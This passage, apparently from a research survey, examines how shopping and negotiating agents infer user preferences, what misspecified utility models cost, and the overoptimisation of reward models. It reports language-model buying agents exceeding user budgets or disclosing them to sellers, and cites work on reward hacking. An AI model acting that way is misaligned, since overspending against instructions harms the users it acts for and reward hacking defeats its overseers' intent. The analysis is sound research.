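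Wording also matters. The laptop question could be "P alone, or D and W?" or "Would you pay more to get your laptop sooner and with a longer warranty?" Both describe the same two deals, but the second presents the higher price as a payment for something extra, so some users may answer it differently. The agent could ask both ways and act only if the replies agree. Asking twice doubles the disutility of asking. Since one reliable answer is worth 0.028, each question's disutility would then have to be less than 0.014.

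While the user considers a question, the sellers might withdraw both offers, leaving the user with nothing. If the offers remain open, asking raises expected utility from 22/36 to 23/36, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of losing them is below 1 in 23, or about 4 per cent. An agent with a minute to negotiate will often face a higher risk.

A user who expects urgent choices can set a rule in advance, such as "if you can't reach me, take the cheaper one". The user doesn't need a preference between every pair of deals to do this, and the decision stays with them instead of depending on a selection rule they can't see inside a solver.

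### Telling an unknown preference from an absent one

If the user has a preference that the agent doesn't know, another question may be worth its price. If there is no preference, the answer may be little more than noise. One reply can't distinguish the two, because a person with no settled view can still name a laptop. The agent would need to see how replies behave when the question comes back later, or when one of the deals gets slightly better:

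| The user's position | Same question a week later | One deal improves slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Has a clear preference | Same answer | Usually the same answer |
| Is indifferent | "Either is fine" | The improved deal wins |
| Can't tell the deals apart | "Can't tell", or a guess | No change until the difference is noticeable |
| Finds them incomparable | "Can't say", or an answer that varies | No change, even when the improvement is obvious |

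The most useful test, in the last column, is to add a free mouse to one of two laptops. A user who is indifferent between the laptops should then choose the one with the mouse. If the user notices the mouse, values it and still can't choose, the laptops were not equally good. The user with separate standards for work and leisure would stay undecided until P alone became at least as good for leisure as D and W, an improvement of 0.5.

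A consistent answer a week later is weaker evidence, because the user may remember the first answer and repeat it. Changing the wording and the order of the options would help. So would offering an "I can't say" option, provided that choosing it takes as much effort as giving an answer. Otherwise, tired users will choose it to finish sooner.

Reversals can also help distinguish conflicting standards from carelessness. In Benavoli and colleagues' model of forced choice, answers vary only when the user's standards favor different options. The user above gives P alone an average lead of 0.05 and reverses a third of the time. If one laptop led another by 0.05 on both standards, the same user would never reverse. A careless user with a single utility function would reverse equally often on both pairs, because the lead is the same. An agent could therefore include a few pairs in which one deal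 is slightly better on every issue. If the user consistently chooses the better deal in these pairs and reverses only on trade-offs, conflicting standards are a better explanation than carelessness.

Some users who seem to find two options incomparable may only need more facts. Bob, for example, might be able to choose after the trial lessons. If a laptop buyer can choose after learning how often one of the models breaks down, the agent should have supplied the repair record before asking again. The case for presenting both offers and leaving the choice to the buyer is strongest when the buyer knows all the facts and still can't choose.

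Simulated users with one complete utility function can't provide this evidence, because the programmer has already decided that a preference exists. That rules out ANAC and most of the experiments described so far. Researchers would have to make the repeated, reworded and slightly improved offers to real people. They would then have to check whether those who said "I can't say" were later more satisfied when they chose from a short list or when an agent chose for them.

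## When the user's preferences do not have the assumed form

Most of the methods described so far choose among functions of a form that the developer fixed in advance, usually additive. If no function of that form can represent the user's real preferences, the model is misspecified. Ranking more outcomes can reduce underdetermination, but it cannot correct misspecification, because it shrinks the compatible region without adding any function that the assumed form excludes.

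### A buyer whose preferences do not add up

Suppose the laptop buyer leaves next week for a year abroad. A laptop that arrives in time is a risk if nobody will repair it there, and a long warranty is little use on a laptop that arrives too late. So fast delivery and a long warranty are worth much more together than separately. The table compares the buyer's true utilities with those given by an additive function with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

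| Outcome | True utility | Additive function |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1 |
| P and D | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **D and W** | **0.8** | **0.4** |
| P and W | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| P alone | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D alone | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| W alone | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| None of the three | 0 | 0 |

The additive function fits seven of the eight deals exactly but is badly wrong about the eighth. No other choice of weights would give the correct order. The user prefers P alone to D alone, which requires p > d, but also prefers D and W together to P and W together, which requires d + w > p + w, and so d > p.

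The user's original ranking, P alone above D alone above W alone, does not reveal this. Many additive functions fit the ranking, and all of them rate P and W above D and W. If two sellers offer those two deals, an agent that fits a single function chooses P and W, whichever of these functions its search returned. An agent that guards against every compatible function finds that P and W is necessarily preferred, with a maximum regret of zero. An agent that averages under the uniform prior expects P and W to be better by 1/3 and assigns a probability of 1 to its being better. All three buy the wrong laptop because they consider only additive functions.

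An agent that chooses questions by their value doesn't do any better. It is already certain how the user would answer "P and W, or D and W?", so it calculates that the question has no value and never asks it.

The same failure occurs with preferences about risk. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) gives an example of a person who follows cumulative prospect theory, distorting probabilities and judging results as gains or losses. If the analyst assumes expected utility instead, the set of utility functions the analyst keeps for safety does not contain the true one.

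### The independence condition

Additivity depends on separability. *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (2018) calls a set of issues separable if a person's preferences over results on those issues do not depend on the results on the others. For the laptop buyer, each single issue is separable, since a low price, fast delivery and a long warranty are always improvements. Price and delivery together are not separable, because the buyer would rather have the low price if the warranty is short and the fast delivery if it is long.

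An additive function can represent a user's preferences only if every set of issues is separable, so a developer who checks the issues one at a time can miss a set that isn't separable. Even when every set is separable, an additive function may not exist. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed this in 1959 for rankings over five yes/no issues.

Sometimes an issue cannot be scored separately from the others. Bigot, Fargier and colleagues (2012), in *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings*, describe a diner who prefers beef to fish when the meal comes with red wine and mustard, but fish to beef when it comes with white wine and lemon. Fixed scores for beef and fish cannot represent both preferences, because the score for beef would have to be both higher and lower than the score for fish.

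### Forms that allow issues to interact

A generalised additive utility function adds up scores for groups of issues, and the groups may overlap. Bigot and colleagues represent the diner's preferences with two tables of scores, one for the dish and the wine and one for the dish and the condiment. Beef with red wine scores 5 and beef with mustard scores 7, so beef with both scores 12. The function's degree is the number of issues in its largest group. An additive function has degree 1, and a function with a single group containing every issue can represent any ranking.

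Scores are harder to interpret when tables overlap. In an additive model, a higher score for beef means that the user prefers beef, other things being equal. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) explains that with overlapping tables, utility can shift from one table to another through the issue they share. For example, adding 1 to both beef entries in the wine table and subtracting 1 from both in the condiment table leaves every meal's total unchanged. An agent therefore can't ask the user about one table in isolation. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) calls this a problem for elicitation and defines local scores that depend on fixing the neighbouring issues.

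The Choquet integral gives a weight to every set of issues. With yes/no issues, a deal is worth the weight of the set of features it has, so the laptop buyer's true utilities can serve directly as the weights. For scores between 0 and 1, the calculation goes from the lowest score to the highest and multiplies each rise by the weight of all the issues that reach it. A laptop that scores 0.5 on price, 0.8 on warranty and 1 on delivery is worth

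0.5 × 1 + (0.8 − 0.5) × 0.8 + (1 − 0.8) × 0.3 = 0.80

The additive function gives the same laptop 0.68. The Choquet integral compares scores across issues, so 0.5 on price has to mean the same as 0.5 on delivery, and someone has to construct scales that make this true. The simpler 2-additive version allows interactions only between pairs of issues. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) learns this version from comparisons of options and from statements about which issues matter more or interact. Each comparison or statement becomes a linear constraint, so the earlier methods still work.

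Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, use conditional statements from the user instead of numbers, such as "If they serve meat, then I prefer red wine to white wine" (*Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences*, 2009). For each issue, the user names the other issues that affect it, then ranks its values for every combination of those issues' values, with everything else equal (*CP-nets*, 2011). This suits the diner's choice of wine better than the choice of laptop. The laptop buyer always prefers "yes" on each issue, so the network contains only those three preferences. It doesn't determine whether P alone is better than D alone, or whether P and W together are better than D and W. The network is therefore consistent with the user's reversal but can't express it.

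A CP-net can be consistent with several full rankings, according to *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (2012), so it may not settle a choice between two offers. If the dependencies do not form a loop, finding the best outcome is fast, but working out whether the network ranks one outcome above another can still be NP-hard.

Flexibility costs parameters. These are the numbers needed for yes/no issues, or for the CP-net, the number of separate orders the user must state:

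| Form | 3 issues | 5 issues | 10 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| With interactions between pairs | 6 | 15 | 55 |
| With any interactions | 7 | 31 | 1,023 |
| CP-net, each issue depending on at most one other | up to 5 | up to 9 | up to 19 |

The number of unknowns grows faster when issues have more values. Ten issues with five values each need fifty scores in the additive form, but tables for every pair of issues need 1,125 entries. More unknowns require more examples. Bigot and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree, a manageable number of error-free random comparisons is enough to predict most new ones. With ten yes/no issues, however, the number of unknowns their guarantee depends on rises from 21 at degree 1 to 201 at degree 2. They expect small degrees to be enough because people "usually have very local preferences", but they do not test this.

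### Predicting only when the simplest models agree

Reproducing the laptop buyer's order requires only one interaction. If the weights stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the function adds a bonus of 0.4 when D and W occur together, it ranks all eight deals correctly. But a function with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 and a penalty of 0.15 when P and W occur together does too. Even a complete ranking is therefore not enough to determine whether delivery and warranty reinforce each other or a low price and a long warranty partly duplicate each other. *Robust stochastic sorting with interacting criteria hierarchically structured* (2020) describes how to find a smallest set of interacting pairs that reproduces the user's answers. For this buyer, that set would contain one pair, which could be either D and W or P and W.

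Both functions get the utilities wrong. When rescaled so that the best deal is worth 1, they assign P alone 0.43 and 0.53, but the true value is 0.6. The richer form corrects the order, but the ranked examples again don't determine the utilities.

Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions*, deal with this by making a prediction only when all the simplest models that fit agree on it. Their method handles yes/no features and works as follows:

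1. Find the lowest degree at which some model fits all the user's comparisons.
2. Among models of that degree, keep those with the fewest terms, and among these, the ones whose terms involve the fewest features in total.
3. To test whether A is better than B, look for one of these models, with values that fit the comparisons, that rates B at least as high as A. If there is none, predict A. If the same test in the other direction also fails, predict nothing.

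Finding the lowest degree is fast, but finding the fewest terms is NP-hard. An integer program can still do it for the eight features used in the tests.

Suppose the method receives the buyer's original ranking and the fact that W alone is better than nothing. An additive model fits, so the method predicts that the buyer prefers P and W to D and W, and it is as wrong as the others. If the buyer then says that D and W is better, no additive model fits, and two simplest models remain, one with a D–W interaction and one with a P–W interaction. Both rate P and D above P and W, so the method correctly predicts that preference. They disagree about P alone against D and W, so the method makes no prediction there, but it still assumes that one of the simplest models is right.

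Gilbert and colleagues tested the method on the film ratings of 50 real users, describing each film by eight genres. (The paper's stated training sizes for this test are inconsistent.)

| Method | Share of pairs predicted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest models agree | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Linear regression | 1 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Support vector machine | 1 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

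Precision is the share of predictions that were right, counting any prediction about two films with equal ratings as wrong. Recall is the share of pairs with different ratings that the method predicted correctly, which was 0.90 for linear regression. Its precision is low mostly because it always makes a prediction, even for ties, which by these figures made up about four pairs in ten. The cautious method's advantage therefore comes largely from making no prediction when the user has no preference, which is useful to an agent that can defer.

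In simulations with interacting features, the method was right on more than 85 per cent of the pairs it predicted at almost every training size. With at least 50 training comparisons, its combined score for precision and recall was close to those of regression and the support vector machine, and with at least 170 it was clearly higher. A ranking of 19 outcomes gives 171 comparisons, so a user would have to rank a fairly long list before the method's caution gave it a clear advantage on that measure.

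### Detecting a wrong form

A perfect fit on a few examples is weak evidence that a user's preferences are additive. The laptop buyer's violation involves four deals, which are P alone, D alone, P and W, and D and W. If the user leaves any one of these unranked, some additive function fits the ranking, even if it includes the other seven deals. A random selection of four deals includes all four of these with probability 1/70, and a random selection of six does so with probability 3/14.

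If the user does rank all four, the linear program returns exactly the same slack as it did earlier, when the same answers were an example of a user's mistake. Bigot and colleagues likewise note that their program has no solution when the examples are noisy or the chosen degree is too low. An agent that discards comparisons until the rest fit would discard a true answer. If it searched for the highest rank correlation instead, it could reach 0.976 on all eight deals and mistake the remaining disagreement for a user error.

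A probability model can hide the conflict. Under additivity, both of the buyer's answers depend only on p − d. One answer favors p > d and the other favors p < d, so the Bradley–Terry likelihood is highest at p = d. The agent concludes that the user is nearly indifferent between a low price and fast delivery, even though the user has a clear preference in each context.

Repeating the questions helps to separate the two explanations, because careless answers vary, while a wrong form produces the same contradiction each time. If the user answered both questions ten times and never changed an answer, the best additive model would give those twenty answers a probability of about one in a million. As with the earlier repeat questions, the agent would have to vary the wording so that the user doesn't answer from memory.

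The same problem arises when a robot infers a person's goals from physical corrections. The robot in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) estimates how well its assumed goals explain a correction and learns less when they explain it badly. This significantly reduced unintended learning without hurting performance when the correction was relevant. It would not help the laptop buyer, because the additive model explains the buyer's first answers perfectly. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) acknowledges that a wrong form, especially a flexible one, can fit the data well enough that the remaining error looks like slight noise. The method also cannot distinguish a wrong set of goals from a wrong model of how people behave.

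People's answers are noisy enough to make this a practical difficulty. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Boestler and others in which participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. When the researchers repeated certain comparisons across sessions, 10 to 18 per cent of answers differed from the participant's own majority choice. If errors were independent and occurred at that rate, a user with perfectly additive preferences would contradict additivity on a pair of questions like the buyer's 18 to 30 per cent of the time. Many participants' weights also changed between sessions, so a contradiction may mean that the user has changed their mind.

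Keswani and colleagues also simulated users whose preferences included interactions and fitted linear functions to their answers. Accuracy fell as the number of interactions grew. Actively chosen questions still did better than random ones when there were few interactions, but the advantage shrank as the mismatch grew. Accuracy also fell when the simulated users cared about features missing from the model, and an agent might mistake a missing feature for an interaction. A few questions about pairs whose order the model already predicts confidently would take little time and are the most likely to show that the assumed form is wrong.

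If the slack persists, the agent can raise the degree one step at a time, as Bigot and colleagues suggest, until the function covers the examples well. A high enough degree covers any consistent set of answers, including mistaken ones, so better coverage alone is not evidence for the richer function. The agent should also check whether that function better predicts answers it has not yet used. A short ranking leaves few such answers.

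### How often additivity fails

The tests that show good results from short rankings do not show how well a method works when the user's preferences lack the assumed form. Tsimpoukis and colleagues, Wójcik and colleagues, and the organisers of the 2019 competition all drew their rankings from additive functions. Bagga and colleagues also fitted an additive formula to simulated users. In the tests with additive users, a perfect fit always existed, so those tests show how well a method finds the right function when the form is right.

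Evidence from real people is indirect. Keswani and colleagues cite Cohen and Ahn (2016), who fitted linear and non-linear models to people's answers about moral dilemmas and found that exponential models often did best. Choosing a laptop may be simpler than resolving a moral dilemma. The heart transplant participants also gave real answers, but the additive functions' errors on new questions could have had several causes.

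The closest test of utility forms on ordinary choices concerns public budgets. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025) asked Israeli voters for their ideal division of a budget, then had them choose between pairs of other divisions. They analysed 1,778 sets of answers that passed attention checks. None of five standard formulas consistently predicted most participants' choices. Even when each issue could have its own weight, fewer than 20 per cent of participants were fully consistent with the family of distance formulas tested.

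These results count against particular formulas more than against additivity. Several of the formulas are additive, meaning that they rank budgets by a sum of one term per issue, but additive functions can also take shapes that the researchers did not test. Full consistency is also a severe standard, because someone whose preferences fit a formula exactly but who errs on one answer in ten would answer ten questions without an error only 35 per cent of the time. A preliminary poll came closer to testing additivity, though across years rather than issues. About 60 per cent of participants compared two-year budgets in a way consistent with adding the utilities of the two years.

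Another approach is to compare forms on the same data. *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria* (2019) compares an additive sorting method, an additive function with pairwise interactions, and a Choquet model on nine public datasets. Such a comparison can show which form predicts better overall, but not how many users have non-additive preferences. Gilbert and colleagues' method comes closer to measuring this because it calculates the lowest degree that fits each user's comparisons, but they do not report the distribution of those degrees among the 50 film raters. Genres also leave out much of what people like about a film.

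A direct test would ask real users the laptop buyer's two questions about contracts they might sign. The first is whether they prefer one improvement to another, and the second is whether they still do when a third issue changes in both contracts. The test would also repeat some questions exactly, to measure how often people contradict themselves for other reasons. Suppose 18 per cent of answers change on exact repeats, as they would if each answer had an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If 18 per cent also change when the third issue changes, there is no sign of interaction. If 34 per cent change, about a quarter of the users have a real reversal. The researchers would have to match the pairs for difficulty, because people waver more on hard choices. They would also have to cover many combinations of issues, because a user's preferences may be additive in price and delivery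 but not in delivery and warranty.

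## What is lost by acting on the wrong model

An agent with a nearly correct model can still choose badly, because the loss depends on which outcomes are on offer. Suppose it has fitted weights of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to the laptop ranking, but the user's true weights are (0.4, 0.35, 0.25). Both sets fit the ranking, and the orderings they imply have a correlation of 0.976, as worked out earlier. If the choice is between P alone and D and W together, the agent buys P alone, because it values P at 0.6 and the other two at 0.4. The user values P at 0.4 and the other two at 0.6, so the user loses 0.20.

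Averaged over all 28 pairs of deals, the loss is only about 0.007, because the agent would choose correctly between any other two.

### How large the loss can be

If the agent's estimate of every available outcome is within e of the true utility, the user loses at most 2e. To see why, write Û for estimated utility and U for true utility. Let a be the outcome the agent chooses and b the best one for the user. Then

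U(a) ≥ Û(a) − e ≥ Û(b) − e ≥ U(b) − 2e

The first step holds because the estimate of a is at most e too high. The second holds because the agent chose a, so its estimate of a is at least as high as its estimate of b. The third holds because the estimate of b is at most e too low.

In the laptop example, both estimates are wrong by 0.2, so the bound of 2e is 0.40, twice the actual loss. The exact loss is the overestimate of the chosen deal plus the underestimate of the rejected one, minus the estimated lead, which gives 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2. The loss reaches 2e only when the two estimates are tied. If the estimated lead is more than 2e, the choice must be right.

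An agent with a real user doesn't know e, but it can work out how far its estimates might be from those of other compatible functions. The utility of P alone could be anything from 1/3 to 1, and that of D and W together anything from 0 to 2/3. Estimates of 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second could each be wrong by up to 0.4, which gives a bound of 0.8 on the regret. The maximum regret of buying P, calculated earlier, is only 1/3. It is smaller because the same weights determine both utilities, so the two errors are linked.

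Good average accuracy does not guarantee a small loss. For example, an agent might have to choose among 1,000 outcomes, where the best has a utility of 0.9 and the worst has a utility of 0. It estimates 999 of them perfectly but gives the worst a utility of 1. Its average error is 0.001, and the Spearman correlation between its ranking and the user's is 0.994. But it chooses the worst outcome, so the user loses 0.9 compared with the best choice.

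Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version of this result for programs that generate many candidate answers and choose one with an imperfect scoring function. They measure the scoring function's average squared error over the answers the program usually generates. They also define coverage, which is a larger number when the good answers are rarer among those the program generates. Whatever rule the program uses to choose, there are cases where the expected loss is at least

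¼ × √(coverage × average squared error)

If the best answer is one of 1,000 equally likely ones, its coverage is 1,000, and an average squared error of 0.001 can mean a loss of at least 0.25. An agent that tests its model on ordinary deals has the same problem, because the deal it chooses is usually not ordinary.

A small e isn't always reassuring either. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can repeatedly reach a goal for a large reward M, but must wait a very long time after each success. The model wrongly assigns a reward of M/20 to a step that is useful only as a means to the goal. The agent then stays at that step forever, because M/20 per period is more than the average reward from pursuing the goal. The 2e bound still holds, but it only limits the loss to M/10 per period, which is more than the agent could have gained even with a perfect model.

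### Choosing the highest estimate

Suppose 100 laptops are equally good for the user, and the agent's estimates have independent errors that follow a bell curve. The laptop with the highest estimate will, on average, look about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. The agent's errors may be as often too low as too high, but by choosing the highest estimate, it tends to choose an error that is too high. The size of this selection error depends on the number of options:

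| Equally good outcomes | Average overestimate of the one chosen, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The growth is slow. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the approximation √(2 log n) for n outcomes, which gives 3.03 for 100 outcomes. Its relative error shrinks as n increases.

If the laptops are equally good, the user loses nothing whichever one the agent picks. The overestimate matters when the agent compares its pick with another option, such as not buying. If each laptop is worth 0.5 and the errors in the agent's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent will estimate the value of the laptop it ranks highest at about 0.75. If not buying is worth 0.6, the agent will usually buy, and the user will be worse off by 0.1.

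Usually some laptops are better than others. Suppose their true utilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, as the errors do. The agent's favourite of 100 laptops then looks 0.35 better than the average laptop but is really only 0.18 better. The best laptop is 0.25 better than average, so the user loses about 0.07 but still does far better than with a random choice. With errors like these, picking the laptop that looks best makes the agent too optimistic about it, but adding more laptops to the list would still help the user on average.

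The agent can correct for its optimism by moving each estimate partway towards the average. Here it should move them halfway, because errors and real differences contribute equally to the spread. A Bayesian agent with an accurate prior does this automatically when it calculates expected utility. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the correction leaves the same laptop first but can change whether the agent thinks it is worth buying. If some are more uncertain than others, it can also change the order.

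An additive model's errors tend to be correlated, though. If the agent gives price too much weight, it overestimates every cheap laptop. A model with three weights can be wrong in only a few independent ways, however many laptops are for sale, so 100 laptops won't produce an overestimate of 2.5 standard deviations as 100 separate guesses would. The bias instead favours deals that are strong on the overweighted issue.

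### Issues the model leaves out

Leaving an issue out of the model can do more harm than misjudging its weight. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an agent whose objective includes only some of the attributes a person cares about. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, such as money or attention. Because the agent gains nothing from the omitted attributes, it takes resources from them whenever that improves the others even slightly. If the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state.

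Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system optimises only the first two. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the best allocation is 5 units of each, for a total utility of 20. If no amount can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and quality and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting point, whichever two attributes the system optimises.

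They also prove a stronger result, in which the person's utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name. It requires several conditions:

- The person always values more of each attribute, and more of any attribute uses up more of the resource.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad for the person.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to outweigh any gains elsewhere.
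- The agent keeps optimising the same incomplete objective for as long as it can.

The second condition holds, for example, when each further unit of an attribute is worth less and less compared with the resources it uses.

A laptop purchase doesn't meet the third condition, because a returns period can't be shorter than zero days. Suppose the right to return the laptop has a true weight of 0.15 and is missing from the agent's model, but the agent has the relative weights of the other issues right. Its choice is then at least as good as any other on the issues it counts, so the user loses at most 0.15. The loss may still be close to that limit, as the general argument explains, because the agent won't object when a seller removes the right to return to save money.

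One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is to make the agent leave the omitted attributes as they are, so that any gain it measures is a real gain. For contracts, the agent could refuse any change to the standard terms on issues that aren't in the model. But it needs some way to recognise changes in things nobody listed.

The other remedy is to let the person revise the objective at regular intervals. If the agent may waste resources, the only safe instruction in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. If it doesn't waste them, the person can list the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource, let the agent make a small change, and then update the list. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, under further assumptions about the shape of the person's utility function. In a long negotiation, an agent could agree terms in stages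 and check with the user between them.

### Searching harder with an imperfect model

Developers of language models fit utility functions to comparisons on a large scale. They train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train or select for answers it scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) showed that too much of this optimisation reduces the quality it is meant to improve. To measure the effect cheaply, the researchers used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people and trained other reward models on its choices. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, the gold score at first rose with the square root of the distance between the optimised model and the original, then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train on comparisons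 without a separate reward model.

For a fall like this to happen, the model must not only make the ordinary selection error described above but also be especially unreliable for some unusual answers, which a longer search is more likely to find. Huang and colleagues study the simplest form of search, best-of-N, in which a program generates N answers and returns the one with the highest estimated score. They prove that its performance can get worse once N passes a critical point. In their tests on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell, while the estimated score stayed high.

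Their pessimistic alternative penalises a choice for relying heavily on answers that the original model rarely produces, since average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on those answers. They prove that, beyond a certain point, generating more answers doesn't make this method worse, and that it achieves the best guarantee possible in their setting. In the mathematics tests, its accuracy did not fall as N grew. The developer still has to choose the size of the penalty, and too large a penalty would keep the agent from choosing good but unusual answers.

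An ensemble is a set of separately trained models whose scores the agent averages or compares. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier research in which both ensembles and pessimistic adjustments reduced overoptimisation. In the title of one of those papers, Eisenstein and others conclude that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes. If every member assumes additivity, for example, none of them can show that the assumption is wrong.

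Neither approach would help in the laptop example, because both would choose P alone and lose 0.20. P alone has the higher average utility across an ensemble of functions spread evenly over the compatible region. A pessimistic agent, which judges each deal by its lowest compatible utility, also prefers P alone because its utility is at least 1/3, while the utility of D and W together could be zero.

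Aouad and colleagues show how the useful amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. In their model, the utilities of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't learn about an outcome from comparisons that don't include it. If a user ranks ten outcomes, the agent can do no better than choose the top-ranked one, whose utility is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Ranking 100 outcomes raises this to 2.51. The achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The agent's distance from its starting behaviour also limits the gain, and the smaller of the two limits applies.

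They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, a √(log M) curve, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score. A plain log M curve explained 99.0 per cent, and a straight line 57.1 per cent. These results are strong evidence that the score grows very slowly with M, but they can't really distinguish between the first two curves. Over the range of M tested, √(log M) rises by only about 40 per cent. The pattern also held when errors changed a third of the answers, though no human answered any of the comparisons.

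Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, draw a much more alarming conclusion from a similar model. They assume that most possible outcomes are nearly worthless, while ordinary or even random behaviour leaves the world in a fairly good state. A very capable agent that optimises a poorly informed objective then does worse than one that does nothing. To avoid this, the objective must contain a minimum number of bits of information about the person's preferences. That minimum is

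(1 / highest attainability) × D

Attainability is the average probability that a capable agent could bring about an outcome if it tried. D measures how much better the required result is than the result of optimising an arbitrary objective. For example, the agent needs about 2.3 million bits if the required value is 0.5, optimising an arbitrary objective gives about 0.01, and no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, whereas a ranking of ten outcomes contains at most 22 bits.

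A shopping agent's situation is very different because its options are ordinary products, not rearrangements of the world, and it can obtain any of them by accepting an offer. The theorem also assumes that utilities are independent across outcomes, which Marklund and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They extend it to known groups of outcomes with equal utility within each group, but an additive function generalises differently, since a few weights determine the utility of every deal.

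Marklund and colleagues also show why limited optimisation can still be worthwhile. However few bits a person provides, some objective that uses only those bits gives better results than having no information, provided the agent stays close enough to its default behaviour. A buyer's agent might do the equivalent by choosing only among deals similar to the ones the user ranked.

### Language-model agents that buy and negotiate

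Two experiments from 2025 measured how well language models act for users in markets. In both, the researchers told the agents what the user wanted, so the losses come mainly from agents failing to follow the user's wishes or find suitable offers, not from failing to infer preferences.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for orders. One version had 100 customers and 300 Mexican restaurants. Each customer wanted one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. A purchase was worth twice the average price of the dishes if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. The customer's utility was this value minus the price paid.

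When the market gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility. The agents did worse when they had to write their own search queries. The leading commercial models still did better than a rule that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes but ignored amenities.

Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. As the list grew from three businesses to 100, total utility fell by 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The agents already knew what the customers wanted, so the losses probably didn't come from misjudging preferences. Most agents contacted only a few businesses. Bansal and colleagues suspect that irrelevant conversations filled the agents' context and brought in poor early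 offers, which the agents then accepted.

In a separate test, every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time. So even an agent with a perfect utility function may not use it to compare offers. These percentages don't measure a loss, because the user loses nothing when the agent takes the first of several equally good offers.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with one another over the prices of electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and the user's budget, and had instructions to get the lowest price it could and reject anything over budget. The seller's agent also knew an estimated wholesale price. The experiment covered 50 products and five budgets, with up to 30 rounds of bargaining.

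Some agents exceeded their budgets, at overall rates ranging from 0.36 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 11.76 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price. With a budget 20 per cent above the retail price, some agents paid more than the retail price, often after the seller asked for the buyer's budget and then offered a price near it.

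The agents also bargained less when they had more to spend. Across budgets, the largest average discount was nearly 9 percentage points above the smallest. The user had asked for the lowest price in every case, but the agents treated a spending limit as evidence of what the user was willing to pay.

Using a weaker model cost buyers less than it cost sellers. Against a strong seller, DeepSeek-R1, three weaker buyers paid about 1 to 2 per cent more than DeepSeek-R1 did as the buyer. Weaker sellers earned about 7 to 14 per cent less. These figures cover only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, so they leave out any losses from failing to reach a deal.

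Both experiments used models that are now at least a year old, and newer ones may follow instructions better. That would not help a user whose agent has inferred the wrong preferences. An agent that perfectly follows weights of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) will buy P alone every time, while one that follows them less reliably might buy the better laptop by chance.

Researchers could separate poor execution from poor knowledge of the user's preferences by running the same agent twice, once with the user's full utility function and once with only a short ranking. The gap between the best possible result and the first run would measure how well the agent searches and follows instructions. The gap between the two runs would measure how much is lost by not knowing the user's full preferences.

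### When the seller knows the model is wrong

A seller who learns what the agent overvalues can choose offers accordingly, which most of the calculations above don't account for. Suppose walking away is worth 0.55 to the user, and the agent still uses weights of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The agent accepts P alone, which it values at 0.6 but is really worth 0.4. It would refuse D and W together, which it values at 0.4 but are really worth 0.6. If a low price costs the seller less than fast delivery and a long warranty, the seller offers P alone, and the user loses 0.15 compared with walking away.

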